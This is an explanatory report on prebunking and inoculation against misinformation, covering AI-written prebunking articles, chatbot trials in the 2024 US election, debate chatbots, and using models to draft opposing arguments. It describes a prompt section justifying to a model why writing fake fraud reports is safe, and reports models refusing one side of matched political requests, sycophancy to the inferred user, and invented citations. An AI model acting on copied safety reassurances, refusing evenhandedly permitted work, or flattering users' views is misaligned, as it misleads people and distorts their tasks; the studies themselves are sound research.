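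In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the belief that people defended was also wrong, and the chatbot was correcting it. A warning that discredits a source can block accurate messages as well as misleading ones, because it doesn't address the claim itself. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI after their milder warning, but they did not test whether the warning also makes people resist beneficial persuasion. If the health department taught parents to distrust chatbots, some might reject a chatbot's accurate explanation of why the vaccine is safe. Answering the rumour carries less of that risk, because it gives parents a reason to reject one specific claim.

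### Lessons in manipulation tactics

Technique inoculation keeps the format of an inoculation message but replaces the opposing argument with a manipulation tactic. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made short videos about five tactics: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video warns viewers about an attempt to mislead them, explains the tactic and then shows a harmless example, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy* for incoherence. The examples are all fictional and non-political so that viewers do not become defensive. Fictional examples also let a video teach a tactic without repeating a real rumour.

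The largest campaign of this kind ran before the 2024 European elections. Its videos on scapegoating, personal attacks and quoting out of context reached more than 120 million YouTube users. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, tested the videos three months after the vote on 19,735 people aged 45 and over. Participants watched a 50-second video about one tactic or, in the control group, highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. In France, Germany and Italy, some watched a 20-second version instead.

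Everyone then rated statements and headlines. Half of the available items used one of the tactics, as in "Local businesses failing because of teens' online shopping addiction!" The others covered the same topics neutrally, such as by giving the share of Americans with a shopping addiction. The researchers measured whether people could name the tactic, and separately whether they rated the manipulative items as more manipulative than the neutral ones.

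The results are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of those scores, for which 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. The 50-second videos improved people's ability to tell which items used the tactic by 0.20 to 0.38, but their ratings of manipulativeness by only 0.08 to 0.12. Of the 20-second videos, only the one about personal attacks improved those ratings. In the 2022 laboratory studies, the average effect on recognising tactics was 0.50.

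Even the larger effect in the European study is less impressive than it looks, because people who had just watched a video about scapegoating chose from four answers, one of which was "scapegoating". They also did worse than the control group on neutral items, where the correct answer was "None of the above", so it is unclear whether such lessons improve people's judgement or just make them more suspicious.

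The bigger limitation for the health department is that neither measure shows whether people keep a belief after it is attacked. A parent may recognise a headline as scapegoating and still come away doubting the vaccine. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which describes tools to help people notice manipulation by chatbots, adds that the evidence on technique lessons comes mainly from static material. In a conversation, manipulative and helpful passages alternate, and people have to respond as they go.

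*Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance* provides the best evidence that a lesson in techniques can replace a counterargument. Participants watched a video about the rhetorical strategies of vaccine misinformation, one about its factual errors, one that mixed the two, or a control video. All three inoculation videos made people more willing to get vaccinated and better at identifying misinformation than the control did, with no significant differences between the three. But the researchers suspect that viewers could hardly tell the scripts apart in such short videos, so this was a weak test of whether the content matters. The video about rhetoric also dealt specifically with vaccine misinformation, so it matched the later threat much more closely than a cartoon clip does.

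### Learning how a chatbot comes to be persuasive

Some researchers teach people about the persuader instead of the tactic. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play a language model in training. Players predict the next word in a text, then learn to answer questions by imitating examples, and finally choose the better of two acceptable answers. Along the way, they see how a model picks up stereotypes from its training text, and they write persuasive messages about losing weight.

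The researchers gave 274 people either this tutorial or a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, solicited money for no particular reason, or steered them towards a featured hotel. Across the three situations, the odds that the chatbot would succeed were 42% lower for people who had played LLMimic. The result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), and the test came almost immediately after the tutorial or video.

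Fewer LLMimic players than control participants gave to the charity, so the tutorial's effect was not limited to bad requests. Among those who paid, LLMimic players gave more to the charity than the control group did ($71.81 on average against $62.54) and less to the chatbot that had no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). This might mean they had become more selective, but the comparison covers only small subgroups that had already decided to pay.

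A briefing on persuasion strategies is similar to a lesson in persuasion techniques. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that, in a test with simulated readers, such briefings made false AI-written claims less believable.

### Claims that still need their own answer

A warning is the best substitute when people know who is trying to persuade them and can read the warning just before the attempt. The operator of a political chatbot, or a regulator who sets the rules for one, can arrange this without anyone having to write an opposing argument. Users need to know that the chatbot is trying to persuade them, and a label identifying it as an AI is not enough.

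The county health department rarely has that opportunity. A parent may hear the rumour at the school gate from a friend who believes it and has no hidden purpose. The friend may also use none of the tactics in the videos. "A combined vaccine is too much for a small child's immune system" doesn't blame or attack anyone or present a false choice. The mistake is about biology, so a parent needs the fact that corrects it. Spearing and colleagues' results suggest that suspicion alone will not make up for lacking that fact.

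The department can still put a warning before its answer. It might write that parents are likely to hear the claim from people worried about their own children. This prepares parents for the rumour without teaching them to distrust everyone who repeats it. A lesson in manipulation tactics is a reasonable choice when the department cannot predict which rumour is coming, or when a rumour is so obscure that an article about it would mostly help to spread it. The department should then expect small effects, with more effect on parents' ability to spot a manipulative post than on their confidence in the vaccine.

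None of these substitutes will work for the bus-lane campaign. Its staff already know that opponents will try to persuade residents, and they will not learn from a list of manipulation tactics that the journey times in their own leaflet come from a survey taken during the school holidays. They would have to read the case against the lane to find that out.

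## Prebunking messages and conversations written by AI

If each rumour needs its own answer, a county health department may have to write several in a month. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, tested whether a language model can do most of this writing, using rumours about American elections. These are a hard case because many voters already have firm views and officials may have only days to respond before a vote. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reports that *Royal Society Open Science* has since published the study.

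### One prompt for many rumours

For each rumour, the model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received a set of facts and an article from the right-wing news site Breitbart that promoted the rumour. The facts came from "Rumor vs. Reality", a web page where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) answered common claims about elections.

The prompt specified an article in three parts. The first is a forewarning that election misinformation exists. The second is a weakened dose of that misinformation, two or three clearly exaggerated or false sentences in the style of a news report. The third part refutes the claims, explains the tactics behind them and gives accurate information about elections. The dose was supposed to use emotional language but avoid specific names, places and exact numbers, so that the article would also apply to similar rumours. The refutation was supposed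 to use plain language and put figures in context, for example by comparing the number of doubtful votes with the total.

The researchers developed the prompt using a single rumour, that widespread fraud had changed election results. The model drafted an article, people with experience of writing such articles reviewed it, and the researchers edited the prompt and ran it again until the reviewers had nothing left to change. They then used the finished prompt to generate four more articles, which nobody revised, on the rumours that voter rolls were full of ineligible people, that hackers had altered results, that late changes in the vote count were a sign of fraud, and that some voting equipment was insecure or a tool for cheating.

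This procedure requires expert work once, to get the prompt right, rather than for each article. It also requires an article that already promotes the rumour. In the trial, the model had the attack message when it wrote its answer, and participants then read that same message. A health department that only expects a rumour would have to supply its own version of the article, perhaps by first asking the assistant to write the strongest case for the rumour.

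### Telling the model why the task is safe

The task includes inventing a news report about election fraud, which a cautious assistant might refuse to do. This may be why the prompt begins with a long explanation of the project.

A passage headed "Why It's Safe" gives six reasons: the article will say openly that its examples are invented; the claims will be recognisably false or exaggerated; a refutation will follow immediately; the article will concentrate on tactics; its corrections will use accurate information from reliable sources; and the method avoids spreading real misinformation or targeting particular people. Other passages list the benefits of inoculation and promise that the project is nonpartisan and that every fact is carefully verified.

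Several of these reasons also work as instructions. A model told that a refutation always follows the dose will probably write the refutation. But the model can't check the promise about verification, which only the people running the prompt can keep. The prompt also contradicts itself, because it asks for a dose that is clearly false but its closing lines recommend an example because of its "convincing weakened dose".

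The researchers did not try the prompt without the explanation, so the trial does not show whether Claude needed it. The explanation's reassurances are weak evidence of good intentions, because anyone could copy them into a dishonest request.

### An article compared with its instructions

People reviewed only the article on voter fraud, which opens by warning that politically motivated people spread false information about elections. Its weakened dose describes the review of the 2020 vote in Maricopa County, Arizona, by Cyber Ninjas, a company with no experience of auditing elections. Readers learn that the company's chief executive told the state senate that 74,243 postal ballots had no clear record of being sent out, and that people on social media called this the biggest election heist in history.

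According to the refutation, the company's own recount confirmed Joe Biden's victory, with 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Donald Trump, and state investigators found one confirmed vote in the name of a dead person among 3,420,565 ballots. The article ends with advice to check sources and be wary of sensational language.

The refutation mostly follows the prompt, but the dose does not. The dose is six sentences and about 150 words long, instead of two or three sentences. It names a company, its chief executive and a county, and quotes an exact number. It also describes a real event, despite the assurance in the prompt that the examples would be invented and would not target individuals.

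The refutation also mistakenly gives the 360 votes changed in the recount as 0.0017% of the 2.1 million ballots cast in the county. The correct figure is 0.017%. The error does not affect the argument, since both percentages are tiny, but reviewers who were satisfied with the article missed it.

The four unrevised articles follow the rules more closely, because they use unnamed whistleblowers and invented reports. Only the one about voter rolls keeps its dose to three sentences. It describes a fictional "Midwest State" with more than 10,000 registered voters aged 150 or over. The reply explains that many registration systems enter a placeholder such as 1 January 1900 when a voter's date of birth is missing. This is a good refutation because it is short and explains a strange figure that readers are likely to see again.

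### The first election trial

The polling company YouGov recruited 4,293 registered voters in August 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rumours, and then to either a prebunking article about that rumour or a control article about remote work and city planning, which the model had written in the same format. Everyone then read the Breitbart article, which the researchers had shortened to two or three minutes' reading. Participants rated their belief in the rumour from 0 to 10 at the start and end.

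Average belief rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had read the control article and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had read a prebunking article. The prebunking therefore prevented the attack from having its usual effect but barely changed people's existing beliefs. After adjustment for people's backgrounds and earlier beliefs, the groups differed by 0.55 points, which is a small effect by the usual conventions but about as large as the effect of the attack itself.

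The benefit extended to people who already believed the rumours. The share of Republicans who rated their assigned rumour above 5 rose from 75.8% at the start to 81.6% after the attack in the control group, but fell from 75.7% to 73.5% in the prebunking group. For many Republicans, the article was therefore therapeutic rather than preventive. Linegar and colleagues found no sign that it strengthened anyone's belief in the rumours.

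A week or more later, 3,520 of the participants answered the questions again. The difference between the groups had shrunk to 0.17 points but was still statistically significant. The share of people who leaned towards believing the rumour suggests that much of the gap closed because the attack's effect faded in the control group, rather than because the prebunking wore off. In the control group, this share rose from 44.2% to 48.8% after the attack and fell to 43.4% at the follow-up. In the prebunking group, it went from 44.6% to 43.3% and then 42.3%. Prebunking may therefore matter most when people have to make a decision soon after hearing a rumour, as they do just before an election.

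The articles had a weaker effect on general trust, so people can apparently stop believing one rumour about an election without becoming more confident in elections overall. Confidence that officials would count the national vote accurately fell from 6.62 to 6.25 in the control group and from 6.69 to 6.52 in the prebunking group. A week later, there was no significant difference between the groups.

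### Why the rumours gave different results

The table shows the percentage of people in Linegar and colleagues' first trial who rated their assigned rumour above 5 out of 10.

| Rumour | Control: before | Control: after attack | Control: follow-up | Prebunked: before | Prebunked: after attack | Prebunked: follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter fraud | 47.8 | 52.0 | 47.4 | 43.9 | 42.9 | 41.7 |
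| Voter rolls | 42.1 | 52.2 | 43.7 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 39.6 |
| Hacking | 40.6 | 46.6 | 40.6 | 45.4 | 40.0 | 43.1 |
| Late changes in the count | 46.9 | 48.0 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 46.1 | 43.1 |
| Voting equipment | 43.7 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 45.2 | 41.5 | 44.3 |

Each row covers only about a fifth of the sample, and some groups differed by several points before they had read anything, so small differences mean little. The clearest contrast is between voter rolls and late changes in the count. The article about voter rolls was the most persuasive attack, raising average belief in the control group from 4.78 to 5.79. Prebunking almost completely prevented that rise (4.68 to 4.73). Prebunking did not help against the article about late changes, but there was no rise to prevent, since average belief in the control group went from 5.21 to 5.07.

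For the hacking rumour, the weakened dose had little in common with the attack. The Breitbart article was fairly restrained. It cited researchers who worried that some machines record votes in barcodes that voters cannot read, and quoted a federal judge who shared their concern. The model's dose instead featured a whistleblower who had supposedly watched foreign hackers change thousands of votes in real time. The refutation explained how officials test voting machines and audit results, but it never mentioned barcodes.

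A caricature of this kind should give readers only the general protection that comes from refuting a different argument. But belief in the rumour fell among people who had read the prebunking article and rose in the control group. A good reply can apparently make up for a badly chosen dose, at least when the attack follows within minutes. No group read a fair version of the objection for comparison, so the result is not a reason to prefer exaggerated doses.

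The trial also had no group that read the facts without the dose. The control group read an article about city planning, so the trial shows that an inoculation message works better than no information about elections. A plain list of facts from CISA might have worked just as well. McGuire's experiments suggest otherwise, but he studied truisms, whereas Americans have heard both sides of the debate about election fraud for years.

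### AI-written, but compared with what?

The preprint's claim that the purely AI-generated articles were as effective as the human-reviewed ones is stronger than the data support. Only the voter-fraud article went through human review, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the review from the effect of the rumour. Linegar and colleagues also had not planned this comparison in advance. Their estimate is compatible with the unrevised articles having had an effect anywhere from about 0.2 points smaller to about 0.4 points larger than that of the reviewed one. Since the whole effect is around half a point, a difference within that range could be important in either direction.

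No group read an article written entirely by a person, so the trial does not show whether a model writes better or worse prebunking messages than an experienced communicator. It does show that a model's messages can work. It also shows that with a carefully developed prompt, people may not need to edit every article to make it persuasive, though they may still need to check it for errors.

### The follow-up: articles and a chatbot

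Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, ran a second trial in the last days before the 2024 election. It began with 5,432 registered voters, of whom 4,385 answered again about a week after the vote. This time OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the material, using the same prompt structure. Each participant was assigned either voter fraud (rumours about non-citizens voting in Arizona and Nevada) or voter rolls (rumours about dead and impossibly old voters). Everyone read either the prebunking or a control text, then two real articles promoting the rumours.

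Immediately after the attack, belief in the assigned rumours was 0.32 points lower with prebunking, on the same 0-to-10 scale, and after the election it was 0.20 points lower. The immediate effect was smaller than in the first trial, but more of it remained at the follow-up. Trust in the national count rose by 0.16 points at first, with no significant difference after the election. By then the election result had changed people's trust far more than the prebunking had, and Republicans, whose candidate had won, had become much more confident.

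Prebunking on one topic also reduced belief in the other. People who had read or talked about voter fraud became more sceptical of rumours about voter rolls, and vice versa. This effect was 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 after the election, which is, oddly, larger than the effect on the rumours that the messages addressed. This may be because participants had just read two articles promoting their assigned rumours, while nothing had promoted the others, but that is not a full explanation, since the control group had read the same articles.

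The spillover fits Papageorgis and McGuire's finding that refuting one argument can protect against different ones. But the two topics are closely related. Both concern ineligible people voting, so learning how officials check registrations is relevant to both. The result does not suggest that an article about the measles vaccine would protect parents against rumours about fluoride in drinking water.

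Most participants received the prebunking from a chatbot made of three language-model components. The first classified each message from the user, for example as an answer, a question, a change of subject or an attempt to manipulate the chatbot. The second kept track of the script and decided whether to repeat a question, follow it up or move on. The third wrote the reply, using the prebunking articles and the facts from CISA. In the script, the chatbot offered a refresher on claims of fraud, presented and discussed two articles in turn, and then asked whether the user's view of the claims had changed. Users could ask questions and object, but the chatbot did most of the refuting.

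The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article. To measure its effect precisely, they assigned about 90% of participants to chatbot conversations and 10% to articles. The final sample had 4,808 people in the chatbot groups and 624 in the article groups, including a control group for each format. With so few people reading articles, the trial could detect only a large difference between the two formats.

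The prediction did not hold for belief in the rumours. In an analysis with few statistical adjustments, the article reduced belief by 0.66 points and the chatbot by about 0.29, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot had the larger estimated effect on trust in the national count (about 0.20 against 0.02), but that difference was not significant either. A health department with a limited budget therefore has little reason to build a chatbot when an article is much cheaper. Both the article and the chatbot delivered AI-written material, so the comparison again does not show how a human writer would do.

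### Practice against an AI opponent

In both election trials, the AI supplied the refutation. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MindFort, a website where a chatbot called Forty argues for a false claim and the user has to refute it. This is active inoculation, which did worse than reading in McGuire and Papageorgis's first experiment. A chatbot might make it work better by helping people when they get stuck.

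A lesson on MindFort has five steps:

1. The user rates how certain they are of a true statement, on the same 15-point scale that McGuire used.
2. They debate misconceptions about it with Forty.
3. They rate their certainty again.
4. They read a persuasive five-paragraph attack on the statement, complete with misused citations.
5. They rate their certainty a third time.

After the user starts the conversation, Forty leads it by presenting a misconception as if it were true, such as the idea that daily brushing damages tooth enamel. When the user disagrees, Forty asks for evidence. One participant replied that the effect depended on the toothpaste, and Forty asked how they could find out which toothpastes were abrasive. The participant reported back that some whitening toothpastes contain abrasive ingredients. Forty praised the research and added that regular brushing was still important.

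Forty adjusts its demands to the user. When someone asserted that protecting nature was important, it asked them to support the claim. It gave another person the name of a scientific database and some search terms, but told a third that looking for sources themselves would make them better at countering misinformation. When one participant didn't want to do research, it accepted sound reasoning instead.

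Szabó and colleagues compared debating the chatbot with two other tasks and with no preparation. In the reading task, people spent at least three minutes on a five-paragraph essay that supported the true statement and did not mention misinformation. In the writing task, they wrote at least 400 characters refuting four listed misconceptions, using outside sources but no AI. Neither task used the standard inoculation message, so the experiment cannot show whether debating a chatbot is better than reading an article like the ones from the election trials.

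The team recruited 65 people and analysed 61, after excluding four who failed an attention check. Each person completed four lessons, one with each method and one with no preparation. The lessons covered exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature, and took about 75 minutes in total. The attack came immediately after the preparation, so participants had no time to think of further arguments.

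After the attack, certainty fell by an average of 2.18 points with no preparation, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after the debate with the chatbot, Forty. However, a test of all four conditions together found no significant difference (*p* = 0.09). In direct comparisons, certainty fell significantly less after the chatbot debate than with no preparation, but not significantly less than after reading or writing.

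The team then adjusted for how easily each participant was persuaded, by subtracting the person's fall in certainty with no preparation from their fall after each method. After this adjustment, the chatbot was significantly better than both reading and writing. The adjustment cannot explain the stronger result, because everyone used every method. It subtracts the same number from a person's chatbot and reading scores, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. The stronger result must come from another step in the analysis, possibly the removal of outliers.

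Outliers seem to have affected the results considerably. For the chatbot, the reported average change was a rise of 0.24 points before the attack and a fall of 0.50 after it, which should add up to a fall of 0.26 over the whole lesson. The reported overall fall was 1.35, probably because the team excluded different outliers from each calculation. In a separate model that accounted for differences between people and topics, no method was significantly better than no preparation, and reading had a slightly larger estimated benefit than the chatbot.

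Before the attack, certainty rose slightly after the debate with Forty but fell by 0.34 points after the writing task, a statistically significant difference. This may be the most useful finding, because a poor reply can leave people less sure of their view, and an opponent that helps them find a good reply may make active practice safer. Some risk remains, since one participant reported losing a little confidence in their belief.

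Forty has to make users feel that their belief is open to attack while acting as their friendly guide, and Szabó and colleagues think that its helpfulness made its arguments less threatening. One participant noticed that it seemed to change its position. The team proposes using two chatbots, one to attack the belief and another to help the user respond. They also describe a game by Tang and Sergeeva in which players instead use misinformation to persuade a simulated public of AI agents. Players became better at recognising and countering misinformation.

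This kind of practice probably suits the bus-lane campaign better than the health department. Campaign staff who have to face angry residents at a public meeting have a reason to spend twenty minutes arguing with a chatbot, but few parents would do the same about a rumour they haven't heard yet.

### Wrong facts and missing sources

The misplaced decimal point in the voter-fraud article was harmless in an experiment, but a similar mistake in a health department leaflet would give opponents an easy way to discredit the rest of it. Newer models should make fewer arithmetic mistakes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but they can still repeat a wrong figure from a source or leave out an important exception. Szabó and colleagues mention a case study by Malek and colleagues on COVID-19 misinformation in which language models helped prepare the inoculation material, and also identified the misinformation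 and deployed the refutations automatically. People have fewer chances to notice a mistake when a model carries out more of these steps.

A refutation can also be wrong by claiming too much. The prebunking article on voting equipment featured a fictional whistleblower whose company had secretly designed its software to switch millions of votes, and then called the claims "entirely false". Participants next read a Breitbart article about a real error in a Michigan county, where officials reported a count that wrongly gave Biden thousands of votes and later corrected it. The prebunking article said in its last paragraph that isolated mistakes occur, but a reader who remembered only the words "entirely false" might conclude that the officials were hiding something.

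Vaccine rumours often contain some truth. If a model invents a story about a vaccine that destroys children's immune systems and then labels it false, parents learn nothing about the fever that some children get after the injection. The department would do better to give the model a real example of the rumour and ask it to identify the true parts.

The procedure also depends on official facts, which may not be available. CISA's "Rumor vs. Reality" page has been taken down, so anyone repeating the method exactly has to use an archived copy. A new rumour may also spread before any official body has answered it. In either case, a model can still write a fluent refutation from its general knowledge, and readers would have trouble telling that it had no official source. A national page may also not cover local rules. According to Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, the team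 is now working with state officials on chatbots that use each state's own laws and procedures.

### Vivid rumours and readers who leave early

The model wrote emotional, exaggerated doses, as it was prompted to. The dose in the article about late changes in the count opens with "BREAKING" and describes 500,000 votes arriving at 3 a.m., truckloads of suspicious ballots and anonymous witnesses. The refutation that follows makes two general points about how counting works. Long after reading the article, people may remember the truckloads of ballots better than the explanation.

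Neither election trial can show whether this happens, because the researchers measured belief before the prebunking and after the attack, but not in between. They could not have detected a dose that made people slightly more inclined to believe a rumour. The Dutch replication of McGuire's experiment did measure belief at that point. A department that uses AI-written articles could run the same check on a small group of parents by asking some of them what they believe right after they read the article.

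Readers who leave early are a more certain problem. In the follow-up trial, 31% of the people assigned to a chatbot sent it fewer than three messages. The script began with introductions and an offer of a refresher, which means many of them must have seen little of the refutation. When Linegar and colleagues excluded these people, along with anyone who spent less than five seconds on a page of their assigned article, the immediate effect on belief rose from 0.32 to 0.46 points. The larger figure is not a fair estimate of what the material could do for everyone, because people chose whether to take part properly, and slightly fewer did so in the prebunking group than in the control group.

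These were survey panel members who had agreed to take part in a study, so they were less likely to stop reading than parents who come across an article on a county website. The department can reduce the risk that parents see only the rumour by putting the correcting fact in the headline, which the election trials did not do.

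## Strong counterarguments for testing a message

The researchers in both election trials chose the attack their readers would see, but a city that wants to defend a new congestion charge has to guess what its opponents will write.

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers £8 a day to enter the centre at any hour on weekdays. Its press office drafts a one-page leaflet arguing that the charge will shorten journeys and pay for better buses. The staff check the leaflet against the complaint they hear most often, that the mayor hates drivers, and decide that it holds up well. A month later, opponents publish a story that the leaflet doesn't address, about a hospital cleaner who will have to pay £40 a week to drive to work because her shift ends after the last bus has left.

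McGuire's single-session experiment showed that refuting one objection may give no protection against others, so the staff need the strongest version of the opposing case, even if the leaflet will cover it in only one sentence.

### Asking for the opposing case

The staff could give an AI assistant the draft leaflet, a map of the zone, the list of exemptions and the traffic study. They could then ask it for the strongest case a well-informed opponent could make, with a source for every factual claim.

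The assistant will probably find the common objections and miss some of the unusual ones. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) compared 1,039 human essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Given only the question, the models converged on the same few positions. Only 3.4% of their main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% of the human writers'. When the researchers asked for a varied set of essays, a typical model covered about half of the distinct human arguments, and the five models together covered 73.9%. Together they found 98.1% of the arguments made by several people, but only 67.8% of those made by a single writer.

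The models' supporting points also tended to be general and hedged, while people more often cited a specific case. A model would easily object that the congestion charge is unfair to low-paid workers, but it is less likely to give the example of the cleaner without a bus unless someone gives it the bus timetable.

These figures are only a rough guide, because the models were writing opinion essays rather than attacking a particular leaflet. Kim and colleagues also measured how varied the arguments were, not how good. Still, the results are a reason to ask several models and to request the case from different points of view, such as a shopkeeper's, a night worker's and that of someone who lives just outside the zone. This will not fill every gap, because even when the researchers gave the models a human writer's main argument, background and tone, the supporting points varied much less than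 people's did. The staff should also read the public's consultation responses and talk to some of the people who wrote them.

People testing a message should be wary of letting a model choose the strongest objections from a long list. Kim and colleagues tried six automatic evaluators, and all tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unusual ones.

Political slant can also weaken the opposing case. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matching requests about 50 pairs of subjects from opposite sides of politics, such as gun control and the right to bear arms. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a detailed critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a more limited critique. An AI judge scored how evenly each model framed the two sides, with 100% meaning no detectable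 difference. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.3 25.2%. Scores for how substantively the models helped were higher, at 76.3%, 72.8% and 71.5%.

The framing scores depend on what the judge counts as bias, and the topics come mainly from American politics. But the city can run the same kind of check by asking a model for the case for the charge and then, with the same wording, for the case against it. If the case against is shorter or has more caveats, the staff should ask again or try another model.

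The wording of the request also matters. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that replacing one side's preferred term with the other's changed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. A request about a "clean-air charge" might therefore produce a weaker opposing case than one about a "driving tax", though the study measured which side the models supported, not how well they could argue for a given side. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models also adapt to the person asking, shifting to the right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The staff can use neutral terms, repeat the request in their opponents' terms, and leave out that they work for the city.

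### Sorting the objections

A persuasive opposing case may contain false claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) checked 466,769 factual claims that models made while trying to change people's political views, and rated 81% of them accurate. At that rate, an opposing case with 20 factual claims would contain about four inaccurate ones.

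Asking for more evidence can make a model less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that a model that has to supply many facts will eventually run out of good ones. Accuracy may also depend on which side the model argues. Rand told Scientific American that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made far more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, and that the pattern held across countries.

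Some of the sources a model cites may not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 to 2025, models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the citations they gave, depending on the model and the date. Current models may do better, but someone still has to open every source. If the city's assistant cites a university study showing that a similar charge cut shop sales by 14%, and nobody can find the study, the staff should delete the citation. Otherwise the city might publicly rebut a study that no opponent has mentioned. The staff should keep the worry about shops on the list, because shopkeepers will raise it anyway.

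The staff then check each objection and sort it as true, contestable or false. The table shows how this might turn out.

| Objection | What the staff find | Category | What the city does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cleaners finish after the last bus and will have to pay | The last bus leaves 20 minutes before the shift ends | True | Changes the policy: exempts them until a later bus runs |
| £8 is a larger share of a low wage than of a high one | Any flat charge has this effect on people who drive | True | Concedes the point and explains the half-price rate for low earners |
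| Shops in the centre will lose customers | The city's forecast ranges from a small loss to a small gain | Contestable | Gives the range and promises to publish visitor numbers |
| Traffic will move to streets outside the zone | The traffic study predicts this for two streets, with wide uncertainty | Contestable | Names the streets and says what it will do if traffic rises |
| The money will disappear into the general budget | The by-law reserves it for buses | False | Quotes the by-law |

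Staff who support the charge will be tempted to classify the contestable objections as "false". This would repeat the mistake of the prebunking article that called claims about voting equipment "entirely false".

A bare concession is also risky. Allen and colleagues found that unanswered objections tend to make a message less persuasive, so the city should concede the problem and say what it is doing about it in the same sentence. No wording would have been good enough for the cleaner, because the fault was in the policy. Finding such a fault before the charge starts may help the city more than any improvement to its leaflet.

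An assistant can also help draft the answers. A pilot for *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets* (2025) compared replies by models and people for coverage, clarity, persuasiveness and factual accuracy. The models' replies sometimes matched or surpassed the human ones. However, assessors were judging the text, and a reply they rated highly may still fail with the public.

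### A trial with residents

The city needs an attack to test its reply against. Someone who did not write the reply should turn the opposing case into a leaflet, and a real opponent of the charge should edit it until they would be willing to hand it out. If the city's own staff write the attack, they may unconsciously choose the points they can answer best.

The city then randomly assigns residents to two groups. One reads only the attack, and the other reads the city's reply and, a few days later, the attack. The attack-only group can read something unrelated in the first session so that both groups do the same amount of reading. Everyone then rates their support for the charge from 0 to 100. Because the attack may contain false or one-sided claims, the city should give all participants the reply and any corrections at the end.

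The difference between the groups shows how much support the reply preserves after the opponents have made their case, but not how it does so. The reply might have made people resist the attack or raised their support beforehand. Adding two more groups, one that reads only the reply and one that reads neither text, would separate these explanations but double the cost. A city that only wants to know whether to print the leaflet does not need them.

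The number of people depends on the size of the effect that the city wants to detect. With *d* as that effect in standard deviations, the formula is:

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, only half of all trials would reach that threshold, because chance lowers the result as often as it raises it. For 80% of trials to reach it, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. So d = 2.8 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula.

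Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.23 requires about 300 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.15 requires about 700. If the standard deviation of residents' ratings is 30 points, these effects are differences of about 7 and 4.5 points on the 100-point scale. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so small trials often fail to show whether there is an effect. The human experiment in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* divided 749 people among five groups. With about 150 people in each, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.32, but its main estimate was 0.15.

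The city can save money by asking people for their rating before they read anything and adjusting for it in the analysis. If the earlier and later ratings correlate at 0.7, this roughly halves the number of people required. The city should also recruit extra residents, since about 18% of participants in the first election trial did not return for the follow-up.

Choosing between two good replies is much harder than finding out whether one of them works. If the replies differ by only 0.05 standard deviations, the test needs nearly 6,300 people per group by the formula, more than most cities could recruit. Simulated audiences are attractive largely because they seem to avoid this problem.

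### Simulated residents

To simulate an audience, the staff give a language model the profile of a person, such as a 52-year-old who drives to work from the suburbs. They show the model the leaflet, ask how this person would answer the survey, and repeat this with thousands of other profiles.

Simulations can be quite good at predicting which messages will work best. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two large comparisons of simulated effects with those found in earlier experiments. The correlation was about 0.85 across 70 American survey experiments and about 0.5 across 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models overestimated the effects in both comparisons.

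Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4's estimates for the survey experiments were about twice the real effects. An error of this size could make the city's trial too small. If the reply's true effect is 0.15 but the simulation predicts 0.30, the staff will calculate that they need about 175 people per group instead of 700. The trial would then have less than a 30% chance of detecting the true effect, and the city might discard a useful leaflet.

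The opposite mistake is also likely. Hullman and colleagues report that, depending on the model, simulations found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where experiments with people found none. A press office that tested five useless replies in simulation could conclude that most of them worked.

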